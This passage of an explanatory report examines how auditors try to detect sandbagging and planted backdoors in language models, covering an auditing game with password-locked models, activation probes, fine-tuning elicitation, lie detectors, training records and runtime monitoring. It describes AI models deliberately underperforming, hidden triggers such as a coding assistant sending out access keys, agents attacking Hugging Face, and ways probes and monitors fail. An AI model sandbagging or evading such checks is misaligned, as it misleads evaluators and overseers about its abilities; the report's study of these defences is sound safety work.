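The auditors would have learned more from prompting if they had been able to compare each model with the public model the builders started from, because sandbagging models generally gained more from the prompts than their originals did. Few real auditors can make this comparison. A developer may have earlier versions of its own model, but probably none that is both about as capable and known to be benign.

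### Probes on activations

A *linear probe* is a classifier that multiplies each of a model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. The auditors trained probes to distinguish a model's activations when it was playing an honest character from those when it was playing a dishonest one. They applied the probes to the test transcripts and averaged the scores over each answer. They took a high average as a sign that the model was being deceptive.

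Probes were the most successful method of the first phase, though the auditors did not trust them enough to act on them. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tasks, and more consistently than any other model's. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that the scores fell when they gave Cedar its password, and that wrong answers alone did not explain the difference. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

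The probes did not help expose Oak, and they also fired on harmless habits. The builders had trained both Baobab and Oak to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, because they suspected that these habits would set off a deception probe. The auditors could see these false alarms but had no good way to correct for them.

To compare scores between models, the auditors also needed a baseline for each one. They used a handful of everyday conversations, such as a question about the capital of France. Maple's scores looked high compared with this baseline, which made the auditors suspicious of it. After the game, Taylor and colleagues used a larger and more varied set of conversations, and Maple's scores no longer looked high. A baseline can also hide sandbagging if a model's activations already look deceptive in everyday conversations, because its scores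 on the real tests will then look normal by comparison.

One of the auditors' checks did work well. They told each model to sandbag and tested whether its probe scores rose. Oak's scores did not rise, so the auditors disregarded them and avoided being misled.

The builders were not allowed to train their models to defeat probes, although earlier work had shown that this is possible. A supplier trying to deceive an auditor would have no such restriction. The method may also be weaker than published results suggested. The auditors followed a 2025 study that reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated that work in *Did you lie?* and corrected an error in how the published code set the threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

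### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the auditors picked a question that Claude Opus reliably solved and the suspect model did not. They trained the suspect model repeatedly on that one solution, tested it at several points during training, and kept the version with the highest score. They hoped a single demonstration would undo sandbagging without teaching a benign model much.

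The table shows percentage scores before and after this training, including runs that Taylor and colleagues carried out after the game. Bold marks tasks on which a model scored at least 10 points higher with its password. Dashes mark combinations that were not part of the contest.

| Task | Cedar | Oak | Baobab | Maple | Yew | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | **75 → 92** | 80 → 87 | 92 → 92 | 91 → 91 | 63 → 69 | 61 → 71 |
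| BigCodeBench | 44 → 53 | 53 → 59 | 53 → 55 | 57 → 57 | 40 → 40 | 39 → 47 |
| Intercode CTF | **31 → 59** | **28 → 64** | – | – | 18 → 25 | 21 → 25 |
| GPQA Diamond | 37 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 55 → 65 | 49 → 54 | 26 → 35 | 30 → 36 |
| Tic-tac-toe | **59 → 100** | – | 28 → 98 | 5 → 59 | – | 97 → 100 |

Training on one demonstration elicited the hidden ability in every sandbagging model. Each model matched or slightly exceeded its score with the password, except Oak, which scored well above it. On Intercode CTF, Oak scored 28% without its password, 41% with it, and 64% after training. An auditor who attributed the whole 36-point gain from training to sandbagging would have overestimated the sandbagging, since the password raised the score by only 13 points.

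It detected sandbagging better than anything else the auditors tried, but it still produced false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the auditors convinced that it was sandbagging. The problem was worse in tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always responds to the same moves in the same way, so a model can win every game by copying the demonstration. Even in the first phase, putting a winning game in the prompt had raised Maple's score from 5% to 48%, and the auditors had taken this as strong evidence that it was sandbagging.

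Without tic-tac-toe, the gains in the table separate sandbagging models from benign ones fairly well. Cedar and Oak account for every gain of 17 points or more, and no benign model gained more than about 10. A cut-off of 15 points would have flagged only sandbagging models. But that cut-off is chosen in hindsight, from so few models that it might not work for others. The auditors' procedure also favoured gains, because the highest of several noisy scores will often beat the starting score even if the training has no effect.

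The auditors ran out of time before they could use the method fully. They did not train Yew at all, and they did not train any model on a demonstration of Intercode CTF or tic-tac-toe. Taylor and colleagues think the missing runs would probably have exposed Oak and reduced suspicion of Yew, but they made this judgement after learning which models were sandbagging. Even with those runs, Baobab would probably have been a false alarm.

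### Training on a different task

Since the auditors had not trained the models on demonstrations of Intercode CTF, they checked whether training on other tasks raised the models' scores on it. Training Cedar on one solved science question raised its Intercode CTF score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41 points, to 100%. Training Oak on BIG-Bench Hard or BigCodeBench did not improve its Intercode CTF score. The auditors took this as a sign that Oak was benign, and it was the main reason they dropped their correct accusation against it.

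This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which unlocking one subject unlocked the others even when each had its own password. But they trained their models on subjects where the models were sandbagging. Cedar was sandbagging on nearly everything, and it behaved as their models had. Oak was not sandbagging on reasoning or programming questions. Training it on either kind raised its score on that kind by six or seven points, but did not train it to change its behaviour on hacking exercises.

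An auditor can therefore hope that elicitation will spread from one task to another only if the model is sandbagging on both. Auditors usually don't know whether it is, and elicitation on other tasks will miss a model that sandbags on a single dangerous skill. The evidence for this failure comes from one model. Training Cedar on tic-tac-toe also didn't help it with anything else, even though it had been sandbagging heavily on that game. Perhaps this was because it could win by memorising moves.

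Improvement on one task after training on another is not a reliable sign of sandbagging. Training the reference model on one programming problem raised its BIG-Bench Hard score by 10 points, as much as training it on BIG-Bench Hard itself.

The auditors also trained the models to comply with harmful requests, because earlier studies had recovered sandbagging models' hidden abilities this way. The models soon stopped refusing, but none improved on the tests and most did worse. The earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the test questions, which may explain why they succeeded.

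### Underperformance without a motive

After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried several methods that the auditors had not used. One was *fuzzing*, which adds random noise to a model's weights. The noise may disrupt whatever makes a model underperform before it damages the underlying ability. They divided the best score at any noise level by the usual score. This ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where Cedar or Oak was sandbagging, and 1.04 where they were performing well. In models that had only been told to sandbag, it was typically about 2.

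The ratio had a correlation of 0.74 with how far a model had fallen below the original Llama model's score. But this relationship held equally when the models had their passwords and were no longer sandbagging. Fuzzing seems to reveal that a model could do better, whether it is sandbagging or has lost some skill as a side effect of training.

*Sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, had a similar problem. In Cedar, one of the most active features on ordinary requests concerned explaining programming errors, which might have made an auditor suspicious. But in the original Llama model, the most active feature on the test questions concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model never refused a question. Taylor and colleagues did not apply the method to the three benign models in the game, so they could not measure how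 often it would lead to false accusations.

### Ten models and one team of auditors

Four of the ten models in the two games sandbagged, and all four were versions of the same Llama model. A team can't repeat a blinded test once it knows the answers, so the results don't establish a detection rate for other models or auditors. They also provide no evidence about whether a backdoor is undetectable in the cryptographic sense.

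All the tasks had clear correct answers. An auditor would find it harder to write a demonstration or to notice a deliberately poor answer on an open-ended task, such as choosing a research direction.

The builders trained sandbagging directly into their models, as a dishonest developer might, so the auditors had no reasoning about sandbagging to read. A current model that decided for itself to underperform might have to work out in writing when and how to do it, which might make its sandbagging easier to detect than Cedar's. But it might also be harder to undo, because Cedar and Oak had only learned to imitate a weaker model and were not trying to resist training.

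Some later work tests models that are told to underperform, and these may be easier to detect. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B, when told to sandbag, favoured certain positions in the list of multiple-choice options, choosing E for 31.8% of questions and F for 26.1%. An auditor could look for this pattern without access to the weights, even if the model's overall accuracy was unremarkable. But according to the paper, a more sophisticated model could copy a normal spread of answers as well as a normal score. A model trained to imitate a weaker one, as Cedar was, might do this without extra effort from its builders.

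Methods that look inside the model can also help both auditors and bad actors. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that auditors could use its account of how sandbagging works to bring out withheld abilities, while a bad actor could use it to train sandbagging that resists auditing.

### Testing whether a model would sandbag

An auditor who doesn't know a model's true ability can still test whether it is inclined to sandbag. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model ordinary data-analysis questions but describes them as a test of the ability to falsify research. It tells the model that it has answered 10 questions correctly, that developers will remove capabilities from any model that gets more than 10 right, and that it must do badly on the next question to stay in use. If the model then fails a question it could have answered, it has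 shown that it is willing to sandbag.

Because the questions are harmless, the auditor can measure beforehand how well the model normally does on them, which is much harder with a dangerous capability that the model may never have shown. But the test is not meant to show that the model sandbagged in any particular evaluation, and it doesn't estimate what the model's score there should have been. It also tests for a reason to underperform, which Cedar and Oak may not have had, since their training taught them to give weaker answers without giving them a reason to.

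### Models that know they are holding back

Taylor and colleagues suspect that Cedar and Oak understood little of their own sandbagging, and that probes and direct questions might work better on models that understood more. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested a version of this idea with lies. They count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. They examined seven families of existing test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They also found that Llama-3.3-70B, the model behind Cedar and Oak, has a limited ability to report on itself.

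They therefore trained 13 new models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One type does badly on maths questions in English but performs normally in any other language. If someone asks whether it underperforms in English, it acknowledges this in its reasoning but denies it in its answer. The other models hide different things, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of inventing citations.

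Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, three of which do not read the model's reasoning. One uses the probabilities of the model's replies to unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after the suspect answer. The other two are probes. When models were lying because a prompt told them to, the three had typical balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where guessing scores 0.5. On the 13 trained models, two of the detectors fell to 0.50 and 0.52. The third, a new probe that uses the model's activations while the model answers a question about whether it has just lied, fell to 0.65.

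Most of the detectors did little better than chance on these models, even though the models' written reasoning suggests they knew what they were doing. This is discouraging for auditors who hoped that probes had failed on Oak only because Oak did not know what it was doing.

An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs, which favoured the judge. They could hardly have avoided this, because proving that a model is lying requires detecting what it really believes. The test therefore could not have included a model that never reveals its hidden beliefs in any setting.

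## What a failed search tells red teams and capability evaluators

An evaluator who calls a model harmless has usually searched for something dangerous and found nothing. The value of that result depends on how they searched and on who could have hidden something in the model.

### What 10,000 clean tests rule out

Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts at random from a large collection, and the model behaves dangerously on a fraction p of that collection. The chance of seeing no dangerous answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the evaluator finds the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

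(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

A limit of 0.03% may not be reassuring for a widely used model. A model that answers 10 million similar prompts a day could fail 3,000 times and still be within the limit. To lower the limit to one in a million, the evaluator would need 3 million tests without a failure. The tests also have to be independent. If the evaluator made the 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, for which the limit is 3%.

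The limit applies only to the collection the test prompts came from. If no prompt is more than 100 times as common in real use as in that collection, the failure rate in use can be at most 100 times as high, or 3%. But the calculation gives no limit for user prompts that are missing from the collection.

In the extreme case of a secret trigger, random testing estimates how often someone would hit the trigger by chance, but an attacker who knows the secret can make the model fail every time.

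Even on ordinary prompts, a model may behave differently in tests and in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible situation, and describes a study of models that often "metagame" (roughly, reason about what a test is meant to detect). These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the scores were useful for comparing models but less reliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

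OpenAI also gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to look for failures too rare to show up in ordinary use. The agents change the task, see how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They are more likely than random testing to find a problem, but if they find nothing, the formula above can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

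### From failed elicitation to a missing capability

To conclude that a model lacks a capability, evaluators need a different argument. It often depends on *model organisms*, which are models that researchers have deliberately given some property, such as a hidden capability, so that they can test their methods against a known truth. The argument goes as follows:

1. The evaluators tried strong elicitation methods, and the model did not show the capability.
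2. The same methods bring out hidden capabilities in model organisms.
3. If this model had a hidden capability, it would be hidden in much the same way.
4. The model therefore lacks the capability.

Developers can use this argument in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments AI developers could make into four categories, one of which is that a model is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. An argument from inability is attractive because, if it is right, the developer doesn't have to show that the model is well behaved or that its safeguards work.

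The strength of an elicitation depends on what the evaluators could do in the time they had. In September, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published a summary of its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. METR had access through an interface for 10 business days and used five tasks to assess whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify that Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold, or to assess the model's alignment. This scope was reasonable for a preliminary evaluation, but it does not amount to a search for hidden behaviour.

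The result of a search also depends on which version of the model evaluators test. Greenblatt and colleagues note that prompting is harder when evaluators can only use a model that has already been trained to be safe or to forget dangerous knowledge. Such training often hides a capability without removing it. Anthropic released one of its models in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 with fewer safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). An evaluator who tested only Fable 5.1 on biology or cybersecurity would be measuring its safeguards along with its abilities.

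The evidence that elicitation works on model organisms comes from small samples. Fine-tuning recovered nearly all the hidden performance in each of the eleven password-locked models that Le and colleagues built. Even if the eleven locks were a random sample of all the ways a model could hide a capability, fine-tuning could still fail on up to 24% of those ways, by the calculation above. The sample was far from random, because the same researchers locked all the models in much the same way.

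How much a failed search tells an evaluator depends most on whether a real model would hide its abilities the way model organisms do. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden capability, and uses a method that misses 5% of hidden capabilities in model organisms. If the model resembles them, a failed search reduces the suspicion to about 0.6%. Now suppose there is an even chance that the capability, if it exists, is hidden in some other way that the method always misses. The same failed search then reduces the suspicion only to 5.5%. Perfecting the method on the same model organisms would lower this to 5.3%, so the evaluator would learn much more by studying other ways of hiding a capability.

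### Abilities and planted responses

Unlike a hidden capability, a planted response may not require any unusual ability. For example, a coding assistant might copy a customer's access keys to an outside address whenever a comment in the code contains a certain string. Any competent coding assistant can copy a file, so an evaluator who successfully fine-tuned this one to copy keys would not learn whether someone had planted the behaviour.

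Evaluators need to be clear about which possibility their evidence is meant to rule out. The claim that a model scores below some threshold, even after training on 500 correct examples, is about its abilities. A low score on a hacking test does not support the claim that a model will not betray its user, because that claim covers every input the model might receive.

How much a failed search shows also depends on who might have hidden something. Evaluators face quite different problems with an honest developer, a supplier who can edit the weights, an outsider who can only poison data, and a model that deliberately underperforms.

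### An honest developer using ordinary training

A developer can hide a capability without meaning to. Taylor and colleagues point to training that is meant to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppresses it. They also point to training against refusals, which developers use so that evaluators can test a model that answers every question. If this training corrects only open refusals, the model may learn to give deliberately poor answers instead, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a real lack of ability.

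The experiments on password-locked models are most relevant here, because their locks also came from ordinary training. A few good demonstrations usually undid them. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on correct examples of the evaluation task to remove any sandbagging. Developers can then base their decisions on the higher score. The cryptographic theorems matter much less in this case, because nobody has chosen a trigger rule and nothing in ordinary training favours a one-way check.

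If the developer is honest, behavioural testing that includes fine-tuning can support a claim that a model lacks a capability. Such testing works best with good demonstrations, which nobody can write for some of the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic distinguishes between CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 capabilities, which relate to making novel ones. An expert could in principle demonstrate parts of CB-1 tasks, but no one has correct answers for weapons that do not yet exist, so evaluators have to infer CB-2 capabilities from substitute tasks.

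Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It finds only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, for which Anthropic had ruled out CB-2 with some uncertainty. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Those weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human experts.

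This is the evaluator's inference applied to a real model. It assumes that the weaknesses are genuine, and any mistake Anthropic made about Mythos 5.1 carries over through the comparison. However, Anthropic did not rely on the argument alone, and released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

To assess AI research capability, Anthropic instead used internal measures of the pace of its development work. These did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. This result would be harder for a model to fake than a test score, because the model would have to underperform on its developer's everyday work and risk seeming useless. But the measures reflect only what employees got out of the model, which may be less than it could do.

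### A supplier who can edit the weights

A buyer who receives a finished model from a supplier they don't trust is in a much worse position, because the supplier can write a trigger rule into the weights or tamper with the randomness of training. The theorems on undetectable backdoors cover this case. No amount of behavioural testing can then support a claim that the model has no planted response, because if the trigger is a long random secret, the test results would look clean whether or not the model had one.

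A claim about the model's abilities is somewhat easier to support. A buyer who has the weights can fine-tune the model on a dangerous task and see how well it does. A one-way check in front of a general skill would probably not stop them, but the supplier could have trained the model to resist fine-tuning. The buyer therefore has some evidence, though it is weaker than an honest developer's.

An evaluator who has only an interface faces a simpler problem, which is that they can't check that the model answering their prompts is the one the supplier will release. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. An AI supplier wouldn't need to build test detection into its model, because it controls the computer on which the test runs and could answer the evaluator with one model and the public with another. To rule this out, someone has to inspect the supplier's systems.

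The buyer can still limit the damage by refusing the model, keeping it away from sensitive data or using it only for tasks where they can check every answer. The correction methods of Goldwasser and colleagues offer a guarantee for some mathematical tasks, but not for open-ended language.

### An attacker who controls only data

An outsider who plants text on a website can't choose how a developer's model processes it. By Kaneko's theorem, such an attacker can't install a trigger rule too hard for a defender to learn from examples. But they can install a long random password, which is easy to learn from examples and practically impossible to guess. Behavioural testing alone therefore can't rule out poisoning either.

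The developer has the training data, which the buyer of a finished model usually lacks. Greenblatt and colleagues note that much backdoor research assumes this access, and that defences often try to pick out the poisoned examples. If a model learned a random password from examples, the password must appear in them, so the developer can look for rare strings that recur alongside odd responses. This is a far smaller search than trying 2¹²⁸ passwords. It works less well if the trigger is a writing style or a grammatical pattern, which need not repeat any unusual string.

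In September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that developers clean up training datasets with AI agents, manual review and quality checks to stop models being rewarded for cheating on tasks. The same review might also catch poisoned examples, but reviewers looking for tasks that reward cheating can easily overlook them.

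If the attacker uses the backdoor, investigators may recover the triggers a defender needs to reconstruct the rule. Kaneko adds that ordinary logs can supply harmless examples. Reconstructing the rule this way protects later users but comes too late for the first victim.

### A model that holds back of its own accord

A model that underperforms for its own reasons can't rewrite its weights to install a one-way check. Training produced whatever makes it hold back. A judgement about its situation, such as whether it is being tested, probably triggers the behaviour, and fine-tuning can often override that judgement. Training on good demonstrations quickly removed the resistance in Jang and colleagues' models. Behavioural testing can therefore support a claim about ability here too, provided the evaluator trains the model on the dangerous task itself. Training on other tasks could miss a model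 that, like Oak in the auditing game, holds back on only one skill.

Such a model may still be harder to elicit than a password-locked one. An evaluator can partly allow for this by training for longer than the experiments required, but nobody knows how much longer would be enough.

Developers also look for sandbagging in what models write. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of one such check on that model. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations of the final model and partly trained versions, then had a model grade them for sandbagging or refusals. Mowshowitz says Anthropic thinks a sandbagging model might not always mention what it was doing, but would probably mention it at least once.

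This argument depends on how often the model sandbags and how often it mentions doing so. Suppose a model sandbagged in all 1,000 transcripts and had a 1% chance of mentioning it in each. The chance of finding no mention would be about 0.004%, so the check would almost certainly expose the model if the grader recognised the admission. If the model sandbagged in only 10 of the 1,000, the chance of finding no mention would be about 90%. If it never mentioned sandbagging, more transcripts would not help. Mowshowitz doubts that developers can count on models continuing to reveal such plans, especially once the models are capable enough for it to matter most.

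Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring found no instances of sandbagging. This is useful evidence against widespread sandbagging by a model that writes out its reasoning, but much weaker evidence against sandbagging by a model like Cedar, which produced no suspicious text for the auditors to read.

OpenAI's guidelines recommend withholding a model's written reasoning from the automatic graders used in training, so that the reasoning stays informative and training does not teach the model to hide its intentions. They also recommend that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which that rate blocks further progress.

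Claims about what a model will choose to do are harder to support than claims about what it can do, because a model could wait for a signal that evaluators can't fake. For example, it might misbehave only if a prompt contained the factors of a large published number that nobody is known to have factored. In principle, a model could do this without its weights being edited, since it could have memorized the number from its training data and could check the factors by multiplying them. This is speculative, and a current model would probably need written reasoning or a calculator to check the answer, which a monitor could see. Such a cryptographic trigger would protect only the model's decision to misbehave, so an evaluator could still bring out the abilities behind it by training.

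### Evidence from the training process

When testing can't rule out a planted trigger, an evaluator can ask how the model was made. The simplest evidence is a hash of the weight file, which the developer computes when training ends. A hash is a short value that in practice changes if anyone alters the file. Evaluators and buyers can recompute it to check that they have the same model. This reveals whether someone swapped or edited the model after the evaluation, but it doesn't show that the original weights were clean.

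For that, the developer needs a record of the training run, including the code, the data in the order the model saw it, the random numbers and regular copies of the weights (checkpoints). An auditor can then repeat the recorded training from one checkpoint and see whether it produces the next. If every stretch of training matches, nobody edited the weights by hand during the run.

Repeating the whole training run takes about as much compute as the original. Spot checks take less but are easy to evade. If a developer saved 1,000 checkpoints, an auditor could repeat 20 of the stretches between them, chosen at random, with about 2% of the original compute. If an attacker had tampered with 100 stretches, the auditor would have about an 88% chance of repeating at least one of them. But an attacker who edits the weights directly needs to tamper with only one stretch, which the auditor would have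 a 2% chance of repeating. The auditor could improve those odds by choosing stretches where the weights changed unusually, though a careful attacker would try to avoid leaving such a sign.

An exact match is also hard to get. Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same terms in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and these differences can grow over a long calculation. The auditor has to accept small discrepancies or make the hardware use a fixed order, which can slow training down. If they accept discrepancies, an attacker might be able to fit an edit within the margin.

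Repeating the run would also reproduce any backdoor that an attacker had planted through its random numbers. To prevent such a backdoor, the developer could commit to the code and data by publishing their hashes, and only then receive the random number generator's starting value from someone else. A dishonest developer who knew the value in advance could choose data to fit it.

The table matches each route that Kaneko identifies with the evidence that would help to close it.

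| Route for a secret trigger rule | Evidence against it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the weights | Hashes and repeated stretches of training | An edit in a stretch nobody repeated, or one small enough to pass as rounding |
| Randomness of training | Random values from an independent party, supplied after the data are fixed | Collusion between that party and the developer |
| Specially chosen training inputs | A complete record of the data and where they came from | Harmful inputs that reviewers don't recognise |
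| Labels in poisoned data | The same record | A trigger that is learnable but too rare to find by testing |
| A secret supplied in the input | Inspection of everything the model receives, including the system prompt | An input that the auditor never sees |
| An outside service | Control of the model's network connections | A permitted connection that someone misuses |

Outside evaluators rarely have this kind of access, and developers have commercial reasons to keep their data and methods secret. A cryptographic proof of correct training could in theory let developers avoid disclosing everything, but such proofs still take too much computation for large models. Some necessary habits are simpler. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping records of AI agents' actions in write-once storage, so that nobody can change them before an investigation, and a developer could store its training records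 the same way.

A clean training record can make a planted secret much less likely. The evaluator then faces the same problem as with an honest developer, and elicitation becomes much more informative. The record does not show that the model is safe, because ordinary training can also produce a model that sandbags.

### Checks while the model is running

An operator can also watch for harmful actions instead of triggers. If a coding assistant tries to send access keys to an unknown address, a monitor can block the attempt even if nobody knows what triggered it. The operator then doesn't have to search for a secret password, and avoids much of the difficulty of recognising one.

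OpenAI expanded its monitoring after some of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical boundary is false.

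OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitors. That is a substantial amount for a large developer, but far less than the vote among 600 relearned models in the theory of backdoor defence, which would multiply the computing needed for each answer by several hundred. The monitoring system has no comparable guarantee, however, and a planted response can cause harm in much less than half an hour.

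Monitoring works best when the harmful action looks harmful. A monitor would be unlikely to flag the tax authority's model for approving a fraudulent return, because the model routinely approves honest ones. *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors can miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards that block an action also make it harder to learn what the model would have done without them.

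An operator can limit what a model that acts through software tools is able to reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI runs them in isolated environments because it cannot yet fully rely on their alignment, and has its strongest models try to break out. The Hugging Face incident also persuaded OpenAI not to rely on isolation alone. A safety case built on such measures has to show that the model could not do serious damage even if it had a hidden behaviour, but doesn't have to claim that it has none.

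### Whether cryptographic backdoors are too remote to worry about

An evaluator with a few weeks and a small team might reasonably ignore cryptographic backdoors and work on ordinary elicitation failures instead, judging them more likely. All the known constructions need an attacker with unusual control over the model, and nobody appears to have found such a backdoor in a deployed model. Ordinary elicitation failures are well documented. Researchers often get more out of a model with a better prompt, a few demonstrations or better tools, and an evaluator who misses these gains will underestimate the model even if everyone involved is honest.

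This is mostly right as advice about how to spend an evaluation budget. Searching harder for a cryptographic trigger would waste time, because such triggers are designed to defeat searching. Other people are responsible for the measures that do help, such as keeping hashes and training records, so these need not take much of an evaluator's time.

But evaluators can have this problem even without advanced cryptography. If they can only send prompts to a model, a password of 128 random bits is as hard to find as a trigger protected by a one-way function, and an attacker can install it with a fairly simple set of poisoned examples. The cryptographic results are important mainly because they show that access to the weights does not always solve the problem.

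The low number of known cases is also weak evidence about a deliberate attacker. Evaluators can try to measure how often accidental failures occur, but an attacker chooses when to act, and a working backdoor would not appear in anyone's records until its owner used it. The seriousness of the risk therefore depends on who supplied the model and what it controls. A developer testing its own chatbot can treat the risk as minor, but a government that plans to run a critical system on someone else's weights has much more reason to insist on knowing where they came from.

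### What developers and regulators ask for

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three AI companies' safety policies, found that all of them included evaluations designed to elicit a model's full capabilities. The policies also set out when to run evaluations, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. A commitment to try to elicit full capabilities leaves open how an evaluator would know that they had succeeded.

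In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic combines elicitation with other precautions. To measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign, it tested a "helpful-only" version with reduced safety training, which did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Testing this version reduces the risk that refusals will hide an ability, but it does not rule out subtler underperformance. Anthropic also says it sees no indication that the model can develop novel offensive hacking capabilities. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but has temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks. The wider margin is a sensible response to the uncertainty, since both statements describe only what a search did not find.

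OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". In its September guidelines, it says safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected behaviour can emerge with each new level of capability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It also plans to use its auditing agents' adversarial searches as a core source of evidence for these cases.

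In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code asks developers of the most capable models to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their evaluations and to minimise the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. This is a demanding standard for the honest developer's problem, but a developer could meet it in full and still miss a planted password, because even the best elicitation methods cannot reliably find one.
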